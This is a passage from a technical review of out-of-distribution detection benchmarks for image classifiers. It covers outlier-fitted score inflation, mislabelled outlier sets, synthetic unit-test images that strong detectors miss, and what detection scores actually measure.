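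| Small neural network on whitened features | 99.08% | 91.41% | 94.21% | 74.54% |

VarRatio, the reference score, uses no outliers. It divides an image's squared Mahalanobis distance to the nearest class by the variance of its squared distances to all classes. An image with squared distances of 1, 9 and 9 is close to one class and far from the others, and its ratio is 0.07. An image with squared distances of 7, 8 and 9 fits no class well, and its ratio is 10.5.

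A linear detector can be trained on outliers using whitened features, which are rescaled so that ID images vary equally in every direction. On ImageNet-1k, its AUROC is 9.8 points higher than VarRatio's when the test outliers come from the same dataset as the training outliers, but only 2.5 points higher when they come from a new dataset. About three quarters of the gain therefore came from recognising the outlier dataset. On CIFAR-100, the detector scores 13.7 points higher than VarRatio on the outlier dataset it was trained on, but 6.1 points lower on a new one.

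On ImageNet-1k, at a threshold that accepts 95% of ID images, the linear fit missed 5.0% of outliers from the dataset it had learned from and 35.3% of those from a new one. On CIFAR-100, the miss rate rose from 26.2% to 79.8%.

Much of the inflation on ImageNet-1k comes from near outliers. The linear fit on whitened features lost an average of 11.4 points on the two near sets and 4.5 points on the three far sets (2.8 on OpenImages-O, 3.8 on iNaturalist and 7.0 on Textures).

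Inflation depends less on the number of fitted parameters than on whether the detector can tell which ID class an image lies near. When Lee and Kang replaced the linear combination of 13 summary scores with increasingly large neural networks, up to 540,000 parameters, inflation rose only from 1.9 to 3.6 points.

To test this, two detectors were given the same distances to all the class means, one in a fixed class order and the other sorted by size. Suppose many Textures images lie close to the class "velvet". The fixed-order detector can learn to flag images near that class, which works for the remaining Textures images but not for plants. The other detector cannot learn such a rule, because sorting turns both 2, 9, 9 and 9, 9, 2 into 2, 9, 9. Sorting cut inflation from 8.3 to 3.1 points on ImageNet-1k and from 16.8 to 6.8 on CIFAR-100, and it helped on all 17 networks.

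A formula for linear fits explains why. Let Δ_t be the shift from the average ID features to the average features of outlier dataset t, measured relative to how the features vary. The best linear detector for dataset t uses the direction of Δ_t. A detector fitted on other datasets uses the direction of their average shift, which forms an angle θ with Δ_t. The loss in separation between outliers and ID images is

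loss = ‖Δ_t‖ (1 − cos θ)

If the shift has length 2 and the angle is 60°, the loss is 2 × (1 − cos 60°) = 1, so the separation falls from 2 standard deviations to 1. For normally distributed scores with equal variance, this lowers the AUROC from 92% to 76%. If all outliers shifted the features in the same direction, the angle would be zero and a detector fitted on one dataset would work on the others. Lee and Kang found an average cosine of 0.91 for inputs that hide the class order and 0.42 for inputs that reveal it. The inflation they measured had a rank correlation of 0.97 with the formula's predictions.

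Fitting on more outlier datasets reduces the problem. With the unsorted distances on ImageNet-1k, inflation fell from 13.7 points with one fitting dataset to 8.3 with four. It was still falling at four datasets, so a much more varied collection of outliers might reduce it further.

Choosing a single constant on a designated validation set caused no measurable inflation. The constant balances the distance to the nearest class against the variance of the distances, and one number can do little to help a detector recognise a dataset. When Lee and Kang instead chose the constant on one half of each test dataset and evaluated on the other, inflation was 0.5 points on ImageNet-1k and 1.5 on CIFAR-100. Ordinary tuning of one setting is therefore fairly safe if the tuning set does not come from the test dataset.

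The measure applies only to detectors fitted on outliers. Plain Mahalanobis, kNN and MSP scores use no outliers, so their inflation is zero by definition, but they could still respond to dataset identity. For example, a fixed score that reacts to blur would do so under both of Lee and Kang's procedures, so the difference between their results would not reveal it.

Their results therefore cast doubt on the older Mahalanobis score of 98.4% on CIFAR-100 against SVHN, because researchers tuned that detector on SVHN images. They do not affect Fort and colleagues' 97.8% on the same pair, which required no outliers. Fort and colleagues' gain from ten known CIFAR-10 outliers may not carry over to outliers from other sources, because the test outliers also came from CIFAR-10.

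## How do wrongly labelled test images distort the scores?

Wrong labels can make outliers look harder to detect than they are, whereas dataset identity can make them look easier. If an image labelled as an outlier shows a class the model knows, a detector is right to accept it, but the benchmark counts a miss. Such labels are so common on ImageNet-1k that we can't tell from the usual far-OOD scores how many real outliers the best detectors miss. They barely affect tests of CIFAR models on house numbers.

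### Known objects among the outliers

*In or Out?* (Bitterwolf, Müller and Hein, 2023) searched 400 random images from each of the usual outlier sets for ImageNet-1k for objects from the thousand ID classes. It counted an image as an outlier only if it showed no such object, even in the background. It left out unclear images, which made up at most 6.7% of any sample.

ID objects get into an outlier set in two ways. Sometimes a whole outlier class is an ID class under another name. Places, for example, has "hayfield" and "cornfield", while ImageNet-1k has "hay" and "corn". In other cases an ID object appears in an outlier image by accident. The "striped" category of Textures often shows zebras, and a picture of the sky may contain a plane.

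Suppose an outlier set has 100 images, and 20 of them show dogs of breeds that the classifier knows. A perfect detector gives the other 80 higher abnormality scores than any ID image. The 20 dogs look like ordinary ID images, so each one outranks a random ID image only half the time. The AUROC is 0.8 × 100% + 0.2 × 50% = 90%. In general, if a share c of the outliers are really ID images, the best possible score is

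AUROC(perfect) = 1 − c/2

A threshold that accepts 95% of ID images will also accept 19 of the 20 dogs, so the perfect detector seems to miss 19% of the outliers. The table shows the results of the same calculation for the shares that Bitterwolf and colleagues found. SSB-hard is a near-OOD set drawn from ImageNet-21k.

| Outlier set | Images with an ID object | AUROC of a perfect detector | Outliers it would seem to miss |
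|---|---|---|---|
| Places | 59.5% | 70.3% | 56.5% |
| Species | 57.0% | 71.5% | 54.2% |
| SSB-hard | 41.6% | 79.2% | 39.5% |
| Textures | 25.6% | 87.2% | 24.3% |
| ImageNet-O | 20.2% | 89.9% | 19.2% |
| OpenImages-O | 4.9% | 97.6% | 4.7% |
| iNaturalist | 2.5% | 98.8% | 2.4% |

A perfect detector would seem to miss about 10% of the images on average across OpenOOD's far sets (iNaturalist, OpenImages-O and Textures). Removing the four texture categories that match ImageNet classes would lower this only to about 9%, because 20% of the remaining textures still contain ID objects. The best model in Müller and Hein's comparison, EVA02-L, missed 10.3%. Its errors on these sets therefore can't be taken as a count of missed outliers, though it may still be far from perfect, since it could be rejecting known objects and accepting real outliers.

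Real detectors reject many images that contain ID objects. *Fi-ImageNet-1k* (Rozumnyi, Suchánek and colleagues, 2026) tested EVA02-L with 21 detection scores, and the best AUROC on the full Places set was 94.6%, far above the 70.3% in the table. Even if the detector ranked every real outlier perfectly, it must have scored the images with ID objects as more outlying than ordinary ID images in about 91% of comparisons. This is probably because the ID object is often small or in the background of a scene unlike ImageNet's photographs. The benchmark counts rejecting such an image as correct, but under the strict definition it is a false alarm, even if an operator might welcome the warning.

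Wrong labels can therefore favour the weaker model. Bitterwolf and colleagues show a photograph of a pole beside an empty desert road. A vision transformer confidently recognised the pole, which is an ID class, and the benchmark counted this as a miss. A ResNet-50 recognised nothing and had low confidence, so the benchmark credited it with detecting an outlier. In another picture, a flying fox hangs in front of oranges. The transformer recognised the oranges, while the ResNet-50 predicted "squirrel monkey" with low confidence and was again credited.

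### What changes on clean images

The most direct evidence comes from scoring the same samples before and after removing the images that contain ID objects. For a vision transformer on Species, the share of outliers missed fell by 25.6 points with MSP and by 33.2 points with the Mahalanobis score. On Places, it fell by 19.6 and 26.3 points. The wrong labels had made the Mahalanobis score's advantage over MSP look about seven points smaller on both datasets. More than 85% of the Species images that one strong detector appeared to miss contained ID objects.

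Rozumnyi and colleagues combined the cleaned samples from eleven outlier sets into one set of 2,715 images, and EVA02-L missed 12.2% of them. Its average miss rate on the eleven full sets, weighted in roughly the same proportions, is about 20%, even though those results use the best detection score for each set. Wrong labels therefore account for roughly two fifths of the apparent misses. The 12.2% is not a far-OOD error rate, because several of the eleven sets contain near outliers.

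Bitterwolf and colleagues also built NINCO (No ImageNet Class Objects), the near-OOD set that Adaloglou and colleagues used, in three steps:

1. They chose 64 classes, 35 of them from Species and the rest from collections of food, household objects and scenes or from the web. They excluded anything that fits even one keyword of an ID class. Sumatran orangutans, for example, are out because "orangutan" is a keyword, although the scientific name listed with it covers only the Bornean species.
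2. They inspected every image themselves. As a reminder of the thousand ID classes, they displayed the five that a vision transformer considered most likely for that image.
3. They removed images with a partly visible ID object, doubtful cases, and images that didn't show the outlier itself, such as photographs of an animal's tracks.

This left 5,879 images, which they released together with synthetic test images such as noise and plain colours.

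Some rankings changed on NINCO. For one pretrained vision transformer, the best score changed from ViM on the older sets to Mahalanobis on NINCO. A variant called relative Mahalanobis, which also measures the image's distance from the training data as a whole and subtracts it, rose from sixth place to second. Among models scored with MSP, transformers pretrained with CLIP led on the older sets, but the convolutional ConvNeXt-B overtook them on NINCO. Cleaning may not be the only cause of these changes, because NINCO also contains different outliers, many of them animals and plants that closely resemble ID classes.

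Yang and colleagues found when they built ImageNet-OOD that comparing class names is not enough to keep a test set clean. ImageNet-O includes "pastry dough" as an outlier class, although ImageNet-1k has the class "dough". Nearly every picture of an aqualung shows a scuba diver, which is also an ID class. Yang and colleagues spent 20 hours selecting classes by eye and another six removing mislabelled images. They also point out that dataset identity can still affect scores on sets like NINCO, whose images come mostly from outside ImageNet.

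The ID images can have wrong labels too. Rozumnyi and colleagues started from a re-annotation of all 50,000 ImageNet-1k validation images that had assigned none of the thousand classes to 2,597 of them. Their annotators found that 962 of these did show an ID class, 980 were too ambiguous to decide, and 655 showed something identifiable from outside the thousand classes, such as a fish called a Denison barb that ImageNet labels "electric ray".

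A perfect detector would flag those 655 images, and the usual benchmark would count each one as a false alarm. They make up only 1.3% of the validation set, so by the same reasoning as before they would lower the detector's AUROC by about 0.7 points. The images are very hard to detect when used as outliers. EVA02-L missed 65.0% of them, compared with 16.9% on NINCO. But the people who labelled ImageNet had already mistaken these images for ImageNet classes, so they are extreme near outliers and provide little evidence about far-OOD detection.

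### The worst errors on CIFAR

Fort and colleagues looked at the CIFAR-10 images that their CIFAR-100 model considered most in-distribution. The top two were a fox labelled as a cat and a kangaroo labelled as a deer. Another of the worst apparent errors was a tractor labelled as a truck. CIFAR-100 has classes for foxes, kangaroos and tractors, so the model was right to accept all three.

The images after the fox and the kangaroo were cars and trucks that the model classified as buses and streetcars. The classes overlap here, so the labels are not exactly wrong. Both CIFAR-10's "automobile" class and CIFAR-100's "bus" class contain many vans. Fort and colleagues conclude that this overlap limits how well any model can do.

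The model's AUROC on this pair was 96.2%. By the formula for a perfect detector, wrong or overlapping labels would explain the whole shortfall only if about 7.5% of the CIFAR-10 test images were ordinary ID images. Labelling mistakes like the fox are probably much rarer than that, but overlapping labels like those of the vans could add substantially to the total. Fort and colleagues show only selected examples, so the true share is unknown.

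Wrong labels can't explain much of the shortfall on the house-number images of SVHN, where the same model scored 97.8%. The digits it confused with worms really are digits, so it was wrong to accept them as in-distribution. Pictures of house numbers also rarely show an object from a CIFAR class.

### A trained class presented as novel

In the ImageNet-1k sets, known objects appear among the real outliers. A researcher can also mislabel a whole outlier set by treating a class the model has learned as if it were novel. *Decodable but Not Detectable* (Balachandran, 2026) describes how this happened in a test on scanned documents. Memos were used as the outliers to make a difficult near-OOD test, but the model had trained on memos, and the detector's ID reference data included them.

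The detector under study, which switches off parts of a network's attention mechanism and measures how the features change, had an AUROC of 32.6%. Mahalanobis and kNN did little better than chance, at 55.5% and 63.4%. After Balachandran deleted the memos from the training data and retrained the model, the detector under study scored 91.1% on memos, Mahalanobis scored 93.7%, and kNN scored 92.4%.

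In the original test, the detector had thus scored memos as more typical than the other in-distribution documents. This can happen when a class lies near the centre of the reference data. A class at the edge can look somewhat abnormal even though the reference data includes it.

Balachandran turned the episode into a test that needs no retraining. It compares two ways of separating the supposed outliers from the ID images:

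- A linear classifier gets labelled examples of both groups. If it reaches an AUROC of at least 95%, the features clearly distinguish the groups.
- The Mahalanobis and kNN detectors get only the ID reference data. If even the better one stays below 65%, the supposed outliers look familiar to them.

The test flags a pair when the labelled classifier succeeds but the detectors' scores collapse. Both happen when the supposedly novel class is actually a trained one, because the network has learned to tell that class from the others, and the detectors accept it because it is in their reference data. With a novel but difficult class, the labelled classifier tends to struggle as well. In a test on newsgroup posts, the unsupervised detectors scored between 51% and 60% on posts about Mac hardware, and the labelled classifier reached only 88.2%. A gap alone isn't enough to flag a pair, because a labelled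 classifier usually beats unsupervised detectors on clean tests too.

To validate the test, Balachandran fine-tuned a ResNet-50 and a ViT-B/16 on each CIFAR dataset and deliberately created 20 leaks. The test caught 18 of them and raised one false alarm on 32 clean settings. Both misses involved CIFAR-10's cats, which lie at the edge of the data in both networks. Twenty of the clean settings kept the networks and supposed outliers from the leaks but removed the outliers' class from the detector's reference data. This change alone raised the better detector's score from 25–78% to 81–100%.

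Balachandran then applied the test to 24 standard pairs, matching each of the four networks with six outlier sets. It flagged none of the 18 far-OOD pairs, whose outlier sets included SVHN, Textures and MNIST. It flagged only CIFAR-100 against CIFAR-10 with the ResNet-50, where both values were less than two points past their thresholds. The same pair passed with the ViT. Balachandran attributes the flag to the pair's difficulty, since the reference data contained no CIFAR-10 images.

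The audit supports only the conclusion that the high far-OOD scores don't come from having outliers in the ID training set, which would lower the scores anyway. Its test can't detect every kind of class overlap. It did not flag STL-10, one of the six outlier sets, even though STL-10 shares nine of its ten classes with CIFAR-10. If nine tenths of the images show known classes, a perfect detector of new classes should score about 55%. The better detectors scored 77% and 80%, probably because they reacted to differences between the two datasets.

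The audit also does not rule out pretraining overlap. All four networks were pretrained on ImageNet, and the test covers only the ID data given to the detector. If pretraining had taught a network to separate the outliers from the ID classes, the labelled classifier and the unsupervised detectors would both do well, and the pair would be classed as clean.

NINCO allows a limited check of that possibility, because most but not all of its classes overlap with ImageNet-21k. Bitterwolf and colleagues found no substantial difference in how much pretraining on ImageNet-21k helped with overlapping and non-overlapping classes. Overlap doesn't guarantee detection. A vision transformer trained to classify ImageNet-21k classified 92% of NINCO's Galápagos fur seals as fur seals. Yet a transformer pretrained on the same dataset and fine-tuned on ImageNet-1k, which has sea lions but no fur seals, missed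 98% of them with the Mahalanobis score.

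## Which easy outliers do strong models still miss?

Plain images are the clearest example of easy outliers that strong models still miss. Some detectors that accept a Galápagos fur seal, an understandable mistake because it looks much like a sea lion, also accept a completely black image. Whether a detector misses plain images depends mainly on its detection score and on details of the network's training. The Mahalanobis score gives some of the best results on difficult photographs, but it is also one of the most likely to fail on plain images.

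### Tests that any detector should pass

Bitterwolf and colleagues published 17 sets of synthetic images alongside NINCO, their hand-checked outlier set for ImageNet-1k. They call these sets "unit tests", a programmers' term for small checks of one specific function. The images include plain black, white, grey and other single colours, as well as noise. Each set has 400 images with the same sizes and file formats as random ImageNet images, so a detector can't identify them by an unusual format.

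None of these images shows an object, so the labelling problems of the usual ImageNet-1k outlier sets don't arise. Such inputs can also occur in practice, for example when a camera breaks or something covers the lens. A detector fails a test if it misses more than 10% of the images, and a good detector should fail none. All miss rates in this section use a threshold that accepts 95% of ID images.

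Bitterwolf and colleagues recommend reporting the number of failed tests instead of an average. A detector that missed every black image and nothing else would have an average miss rate of only 6% over the 17 tests, but it would not alert an operator whose camera had gone dark.

They tested 26 networks with ImageNet-1k as the ID set. The table gives the share of images missed in four of the tests.

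| Network | Score | Black | White | Grey | Single colours |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT, pretrained on ImageNet-21k | Mahalanobis | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| ViT, pretrained on ImageNet-21k | ViM | 0% | 100% | 46% | 0.5% |
| ConvNeXt, pretrained on ImageNet-21k | Mahalanobis | 100% | 100% | 100% | 2.8% |
| ConvNeXt, pretrained on ImageNet-21k | ViM | 100% | 100% | 100% | 0.5% |
| ConvNeXt, ImageNet-1k only | Mahalanobis | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
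| ConvNeXt, ImageNet-1k only | ViM | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |

On the same three networks, MSP missed none of these images. The cosine score, which uses only the angle between an image's features and the class means, also missed none. But in another test, with the ConvNeXt trained only on ImageNet-1k, MSP missed 60.5% of the images.

With the Mahalanobis score, the pretrained ConvNeXt flags 97% of the single-colour images as outliers but misses every black, white and grey one.

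Mahalanobis, relative Mahalanobis and ViM each failed several tests on at least 21 of the 26 networks, while the cosine score did on seven. Pretraining reduced the number of failures for most scores. According to Bitterwolf and colleagues, feature-based scores are reliable only with ImageNet-21k-pretrained ViTs and a few convolutional networks. The results in the table suggest that this still overstates ViM's reliability, since ViM accepted every white image on one such ViT.

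Detectors could do well on NINCO and still have these failures. For most networks, relative Mahalanobis was the best or nearly the best detection score on NINCO.

### A small change in training

The 26 networks differ in many ways, so comparing them can't show what causes a failure. *How to Train Your ViT for OOD Detection* (Müller and Hein, 2024) makes a more controlled comparison of 296 vision transformers on both NINCO and the unit tests.

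Of these models, 222 came from a public collection in which only a few training choices vary. Their pretraining used labels from either ImageNet-1k or ImageNet-21k. It also varied in three other settings:

- weight decay, a pull towards smaller weights during training, of 0.03 or 0.1;
- data augmentation, at seven levels from none to strong;
- dropout and a related technique, which randomly switch off parts of the network during training, either used or not.

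Fine-tuning on ImageNet-1k then took 20,000 steps with a learning rate (the size of each adjustment to the weights) of 0.01 or 0.03. The other 74 models started from CLIP and were fine-tuned on ImageNet-1k with many different settings. Some were "soups", which average the weights of several fine-tuned models.

ImageNet-21k pretraining combined with the Mahalanobis score gave the best results on NINCO, with miss rates below 30%. But two models with nearly the same NINCO result could differ widely on the unit tests. One ViT-B/16 missed 29.4% of NINCO images and 0.5% of unit-test images, while another missed 29.6% and 36.1%, failing 11 of the 17 tests. Their ImageNet-1k accuracies were also similar, at 84.4% and 84.0%, so accuracy did not predict the gap either.

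Müller and Hein list results for 27 ViT-B/16 models pretrained on ImageNet-21k, each fine-tuned at both learning rates. The table shows the models' Mahalanobis results, averaged by weight decay and learning rate.

| Weight decay in pretraining | Learning rate in fine-tuning | NINCO images missed | Unit-test images missed | Models failing at least one test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.01 | 33% | 0.1% | 1 of 14 |
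| 0.1 | 0.03 | 38% | 52% | 14 of 14 |
| 0.03 | 0.01 | 36% | 24% | 8 of 13 |
| 0.03 | 0.03 | 38% | 58% | 13 of 13 |

The learning rate affects results on NINCO only slightly, but it changes results on the unit tests drastically. For 19 of the 27 pretrained models, the miss rate on the unit tests was at most 1% with the lower learning rate and between 27.5% and 83.1% with the higher one. The other eight, all with the smaller weight decay, failed even with the lower rate.

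The maximum logit, by contrast, missed at most 2.3% of the unit-test images but between 43% and 62% of NINCO with the same 54 fine-tuned models. An operator could flag an image if either score flags it. If each score wrongly flags 5% of ID images, the two together would wrongly flag between 5% and 10%, depending on how often they flag the same ones.

Some detectors do well on both kinds of outlier without such a combination. The Mahalanobis score does so when the model is trained with the larger weight decay and lower learning rate that Müller and Hein recommend. Among models trained that way, those with higher pretraining accuracy tended to miss fewer NINCO images. ReAct combined with the energy score did consistently well on the unit tests, and it missed 34% to 37% of NINCO images with one level of light augmentation and no dropout.

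Good results on both were rarer without the larger pretraining dataset. Many models trained only on ImageNet-1k, including some of the most accurate, missed more than 65% of the unit-test images with the Mahalanobis score. On models pretrained with CLIP, feature-based scores often missed more than 90% of outliers, while the maximum logit missed none of the unit-test images on many of the same models.

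The CLIP result doesn't apply to every CLIP-pretrained ViT. In *A Geometry-Based View of Mahalanobis OOD Detection*, Janiak, Binkowski and Kajdanowicz (2025) tested another ViT pretrained with CLIP and fine-tuned directly on ImageNet-1k, and it missed 47.6% of NINCO with the ordinary Mahalanobis score. The much higher miss rates therefore probably come from the particular models or their fine-tuning, not from CLIP pretraining in general.

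### Why a blank image can look familiar

A network's features for a black rectangle can be close to its features for ordinary images, even though to a person the rectangle looks nothing like, say, a photograph of a dog.

In their later paper on Mahalanobis++, Müller and Hein trace the problem to the Mahalanobis score's tendency to accept images with short feature vectors. An image with little variation in colour often activates the network only weakly, which produces a short vector. In their plots for several networks, synthetic images tend to have shorter vectors than ID images, whereas NINCO's photographs often have longer ones. A detector can therefore do well on NINCO and still accept blank images.

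The same property probably helps the maximum logit score. Each logit is a weighted sum of the features plus a constant, so weak features tend to give small logits, and a small maximum logit is this score's sign of an outlier.

Janiak and colleagues offer a more general way to see how distance in feature space can mislead. They split the Mahalanobis score into two factors. If δ is the difference between an image's features and the nearest class mean, the score is

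M(x) = ‖δ‖² · W, where W = p_1/λ_1 + … + p_d/λ_d

Here λ_i is the variance of the training features along direction i, and p_i is the share of ‖δ‖² in that direction. The first factor is the ordinary squared distance. The second is small when the difference lies mostly in directions where the training features vary a lot, so an image can be very far from the class mean and still get a low score.

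Suppose a class has its mean at (6, 0), with a variance of 9 in the first direction and 0.04 in the second. The first direction points away from the origin, so the large variance means that the lengths of the feature vectors differ widely. Now compare two outliers:

- A photograph has features (6, 0.6). Its squared distance is 0.36 and W is 25, so its score is 9.
- A blank image has features (0.2, 0.2). Its squared distance is 33.7 and W is 0.14, so its score is 4.7.

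If the class is Gaussian, a threshold of about 6 accepts 95% of the class's images. The detector flags the photograph but accepts the blank image, even though the blank image is almost ten times as far from the class mean.

Janiak and colleagues found that, for one ViT pretrained on ImageNet-21k, the Mahalanobis score's best result came mainly from the directions with little variance. A detector that relies on these directions could easily miss an outlier that differs from the training images mostly in other directions. However, they tested only photographic outlier sets, so applying their analysis to blank images is an inference.

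### What weight decay and the learning rate might do

Müller and Hein (2024) hypothesize that larger weight decay during pretraining gives the features a useful structure, and that a lower learning rate during fine-tuning preserves it.

Their results before fine-tuning support only part of this. With the Mahalanobis score, the models pretrained with the larger weight decay missed an average of 74% of the unit-test images, compared with 94% for those pretrained with the smaller one, so larger weight decay helps even before fine-tuning. But every model failed at least 11 of the 17 tests at that stage, including those that later passed them all. Fine-tuning at the lower rate must therefore have improved the features, not just preserved them.

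One such change may be that the feature vectors become more uniform in length. The Mahalanobis++ paper compares two ViT-B/16 models that started from the same ImageNet-21k checkpoint but were fine-tuned with different settings, including learning rate and augmentation. The Mahalanobis score missed 13.0% of far outliers with the model whose vectors are nearly uniform in length and 38.7% with the model whose vector lengths vary widely, even though the second model is the more accurate classifier. This shows that fine-tuning can change the lengths enough to affect detection, but the comparison does not isolate the effect of the learning rate.

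### Does normalising the features repair the failures?

Mahalanobis++ uses only the direction of a feature vector. In the example above, the blank image's features point 45 degrees away from the class mean, while most of the class's own images lie within a few degrees of it, so the detector would now easily reject the blank image.

Müller and Hein report the number of failed unit tests for three networks:

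| Network | Tests failed with Mahalanobis | Tests failed with Mahalanobis++ |
|---|---|---|
| ConvNeXtV2 | 5 of 17 | 0 of 17 |
| SwinV2 | 10 of 17 | 0 of 17 |
| ViT pretrained with CLIP | 14 of 17 | 0 of 17 |

This is strong evidence that feature length caused the failures in these networks, because the repair changes nothing else about the method. The earlier success of the cosine score, which also ignores length, fits this explanation. But passing a test still allows a miss rate of up to 10%, and none of the three networks is among the failing models from the 2024 study.

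Normalising features may not fix every network. In the 2024 study, the soups of CLIP models failed completely with kNN and the cosine score, which both already ignore feature length, so the soups' features must have had some other problem.

Removing the length entirely can also discard useful information. Janiak and colleagues tested a version that removes only part of it:

φ_β(z) = z / ‖z‖^β

β = 0 leaves the features unchanged, and β = 1 gives Mahalanobis++. Values in between shrink the differences in length without removing them. For example, β = 0.5 turns lengths of 25 and 1 into 5 and 1.

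The rule for choosing β uses only ID images and gives each network its own value. It combines the number of directions in which the features vary around a typical image with how steeply the variance falls from the most variable direction to the least. Over 21 networks and five photographic outlier sets, the average miss rate was 40.4% without normalisation, 37.6% with Mahalanobis++ and 37.2% with the chosen β. For a large ViT pretrained on ImageNet-21k, full normalisation raised the miss rate from 25.3% to 28.2%, and the chosen β brought it back to 25.3%.

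The average gain over Mahalanobis++ is small, and any β below 1 might bring back some of the failures on blank images because it leaves short vectors shorter than the rest. People can also defeat feature-based detectors by deliberately altering images.

A simple rule that rejects images with almost no variation between pixels would catch a black frame without a neural network, but it would cover only a failure that someone has already thought of. An OOD detector is supposed to catch unexpected inputs as well. The unit tests reveal weaknesses that photographic benchmarks can miss, and they take little compute because all 17 sets together contain only 6,800 images, about a seventh as many as the ImageNet-1k validation set.

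## Does a high score show that a model detects novelty?

A high AUROC doesn't show what a detection score responds to. Some detectors do well on difficult photographs but still accept a black frame as in-distribution, so their scores can't simply be responding to novelty. Li, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions*, argue that this problem affects nearly all current methods and that neither better scores nor cleaner test sets will fix it. (A different Li and colleagues built MOODv2.) The objection is weaker for far outliers than for near ones, because an image that differs greatly from the training data usually produces unusual features, though there are exceptions even with pretrained transformers.

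### What the scores measure

Confidence scores such as MSP measure how sure a classifier is about which known class an image belongs to. An ordinary ID image can get a low score if it fits more than one class, such as a photograph of a desk with a keyboard and a mouse. Li and colleagues used human annotations to find ImageNet-1k images that fit several labels. The networks were much less certain about these than about other ID images, and confidence scores separated them from the ImageNet-OOD outliers with an AUROC of only about 60%.

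Feature scores such as Mahalanobis and kNN measure how far an image's features lie from those of the training images. Training does little to make a network learn features that don't help it distinguish its own classes, as Winkens and colleagues had argued. Li and colleagues trained a ResNet-18 on the airplanes, cats and trucks of CIFAR-10 and tested it on dogs. The dogs' features overlapped almost completely with the cats', and the Mahalanobis score had an AUROC of 53.7%.

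Dogs are near outliers for a model trained on cats, but another of their examples comes closer to far-OOD detection. They trained LeNet-5, a small convolutional network, to tell automobiles from trucks. It classified dogs as trucks with high confidence, nearly the same as for real trucks.

An invented example shows how this can happen. Suppose the network has learned a single feature x, which averages −3 for automobiles and 3 for trucks, with a standard deviation of 1 in each class. Its two logits are −x and x. An image of a dog has x = 2.8. Its MSP is 0.996 and its squared Mahalanobis distance to the truck mean is 0.04, so a detector using either score would accept the dog as in-distribution.

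If the network also has a second feature, which responds to fur, the Mahalanobis detector easily rejects the dog. This feature averages 0 for both kinds of vehicle, again with a standard deviation of 1, and is 10 for the dog, so the squared distance rises to about 100. The MSP stays at 0.996, because fur doesn't help to separate automobiles from trucks and the classifier gives it no weight.

Pretraining can supply features like this one without pictures of dogs, since cats and bears also have fur. But the final layer may suppress them. Rabinowitz, Cruz and colleagues (2025) argue in *COSTARR* that small weights learned in training discard information that would help distinguish known classes from unknown ones. Their detector therefore uses the features both before and after the weights are applied.

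### Is there a right question?

Ideally, a detector would estimate how probable it is that an image comes from the outliers. By Bayes' rule, this probability rises with the ratio

r(x) = p_out(x) / p_in(x)

where p_in and p_out are the probability densities of ID images and outliers. Zhang and Wischik, in *Falsehoods that ML researchers believe about OOD detection*, also defend a likelihood ratio as the principled score. The difficulty is that p_out is unknown.

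Li and colleagues illustrate the difference with a single feature. Its values follow a normal distribution with mean 0 for ID data and mean 2 for outliers, and the standard deviation is 1 for both. A detector based on a perfect model of the ID data flags values far from 0 in either direction and has an AUROC of 85.5%. The ratio r(x) grows with x, so flagging only large values is better, with an AUROC of 92.1%.

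If the outliers instead have mean −2, the rule that flags large values falls to 7.9%, while distance from 0 still gives 85.5%. Distance is a reasonable compromise when you don't know which outliers will come. *Understanding Failures in Out-of-Distribution Detection with Deep Generative Models* (Zhang, Goldstein and Ranganath, 2021) proves that no method can guarantee better results than chance without some assumption about which outliers matter. No detector can therefore estimate the right probability in general, and in practice the choice of detector depends on which assumption suits the outliers at hand.

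Training on example outliers is one way to add an assumption, but it works only if later outliers resemble the examples. Li and colleagues trained a network on keyboards and porcupines, with cups and skyscrapers as an extra "unknown" class. It recognised bottles and cans as unknown, but not hamsters and mice, which look more like porcupines.

### Why far outliers usually have unusual features

In *The Familiarity Hypothesis*, Dietterich and Guyer (2022) propose that detectors based on logits succeed by responding to the absence of familiar features rather than the presence of new ones. In a network trained on six CIFAR-10 classes, an image from a known class strongly activated about ten features on average, while an image from one of the other four classes activated about six. Having fewer active features lowers the logits, including the maximum logit.

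A house number should then be easy to reject because it has no fur, wings or wheels, even if the network has no feature for digits. *All Beings Are Equal in Open Set Recognition* (2024) also concludes that detection gets easier as outliers differ more from the ID data. For far outliers, the assumption behind the scores is often a good one.

The size of the difference matters because feature scores aren't fitted to its direction. Balachandran shows that if the ID images and outliers have the same spread, the Mahalanobis score's AUROC depends on how far the outliers' mean has shifted but not on the direction. A classifier trained on labelled examples of both groups can learn the direction.

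Suppose the ID features form one Gaussian cloud in d dimensions, and the outliers form an identical cloud whose mean is L standard deviations away. If Φ is the cumulative normal distribution, the two AUROC values are

labelled classifier: Φ(L / √2)

Mahalanobis: approximately Φ(L² / (2√(d + L²)))

With the 768 features of a ViT-B/16, this gives:

| Shift L | Classifier with outlier labels | Mahalanobis |
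|---|---|---|
| 2 | 92% | 53% |
| 5 | 100% | 67% |
| 10 | 100% | 96% |
| 20 | 100% | 100% |

The Mahalanobis score adds up ordinary variation in all 768 directions, which hides a small shift in one of them. A large shift is detectable in any direction. Real features are less regular than this calculation assumes, but it explains why the same score can be almost useless on near outliers and almost perfect on far ones.

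The assumption fails when the features don't represent the property that distinguishes an outlier, as in the example without the fur feature. *Don't Miss Out on Novelty* (2023) says that detectors miss such outliers consistently, so collecting more images of the same kind wouldn't help. Dietterich and Guyer add that a familiar object can hide a new one in the same photograph, because the familiar object activates all the expected features. Detectors can also mistake known objects for new ones. When Dietterich and Guyer blurred the known objects in their test photographs, the AUROC fell from 67% to 54%, because those objects had lost their familiar features.

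### Outliers that are decodable but not detected

A detector can also miss outliers that the features distinguish. Li and colleagues measured this on four networks trained on ImageNet-1k, two ResNets and two vision transformers. They trained a linear classifier on labelled ID and outlier features and treated its remaining error as unavoidable for any feature-based detector. They then computed the Mahalanobis score using only the 32 to 256 combinations of features that worked best against the chosen outliers, which raised its AUROC by more than 10 points on average.

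The formula above shows why such a selection helps. With a shift of 5, reducing 768 dimensions to the right 32 raises the AUROC from 67% to about 95%. But the right dimensions depend on the outliers. For one vision transformer, the selection that worked best against ImageNet-OOD worsened detection of Textures and iNaturalist.

On these two far-OOD sets, much of the Mahalanobis score's error came from irrelevant features. The networks represented the difference between in-distribution and OOD images, but the score gave it too little weight.

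Balachandran found a similar gap in 19 clean settings, in which the outlier classes really were absent from the ID training data. They cover images, text and scanned documents, with three architectures and seven datasets, so they are only partly evidence about image models. The inputs were signals from the detector in the leaked memo test, which switches off parts of a network's attention. A classifier with outlier labels separated the groups with an AUROC of 87% to 100%. Detectors without labels usually did worse:

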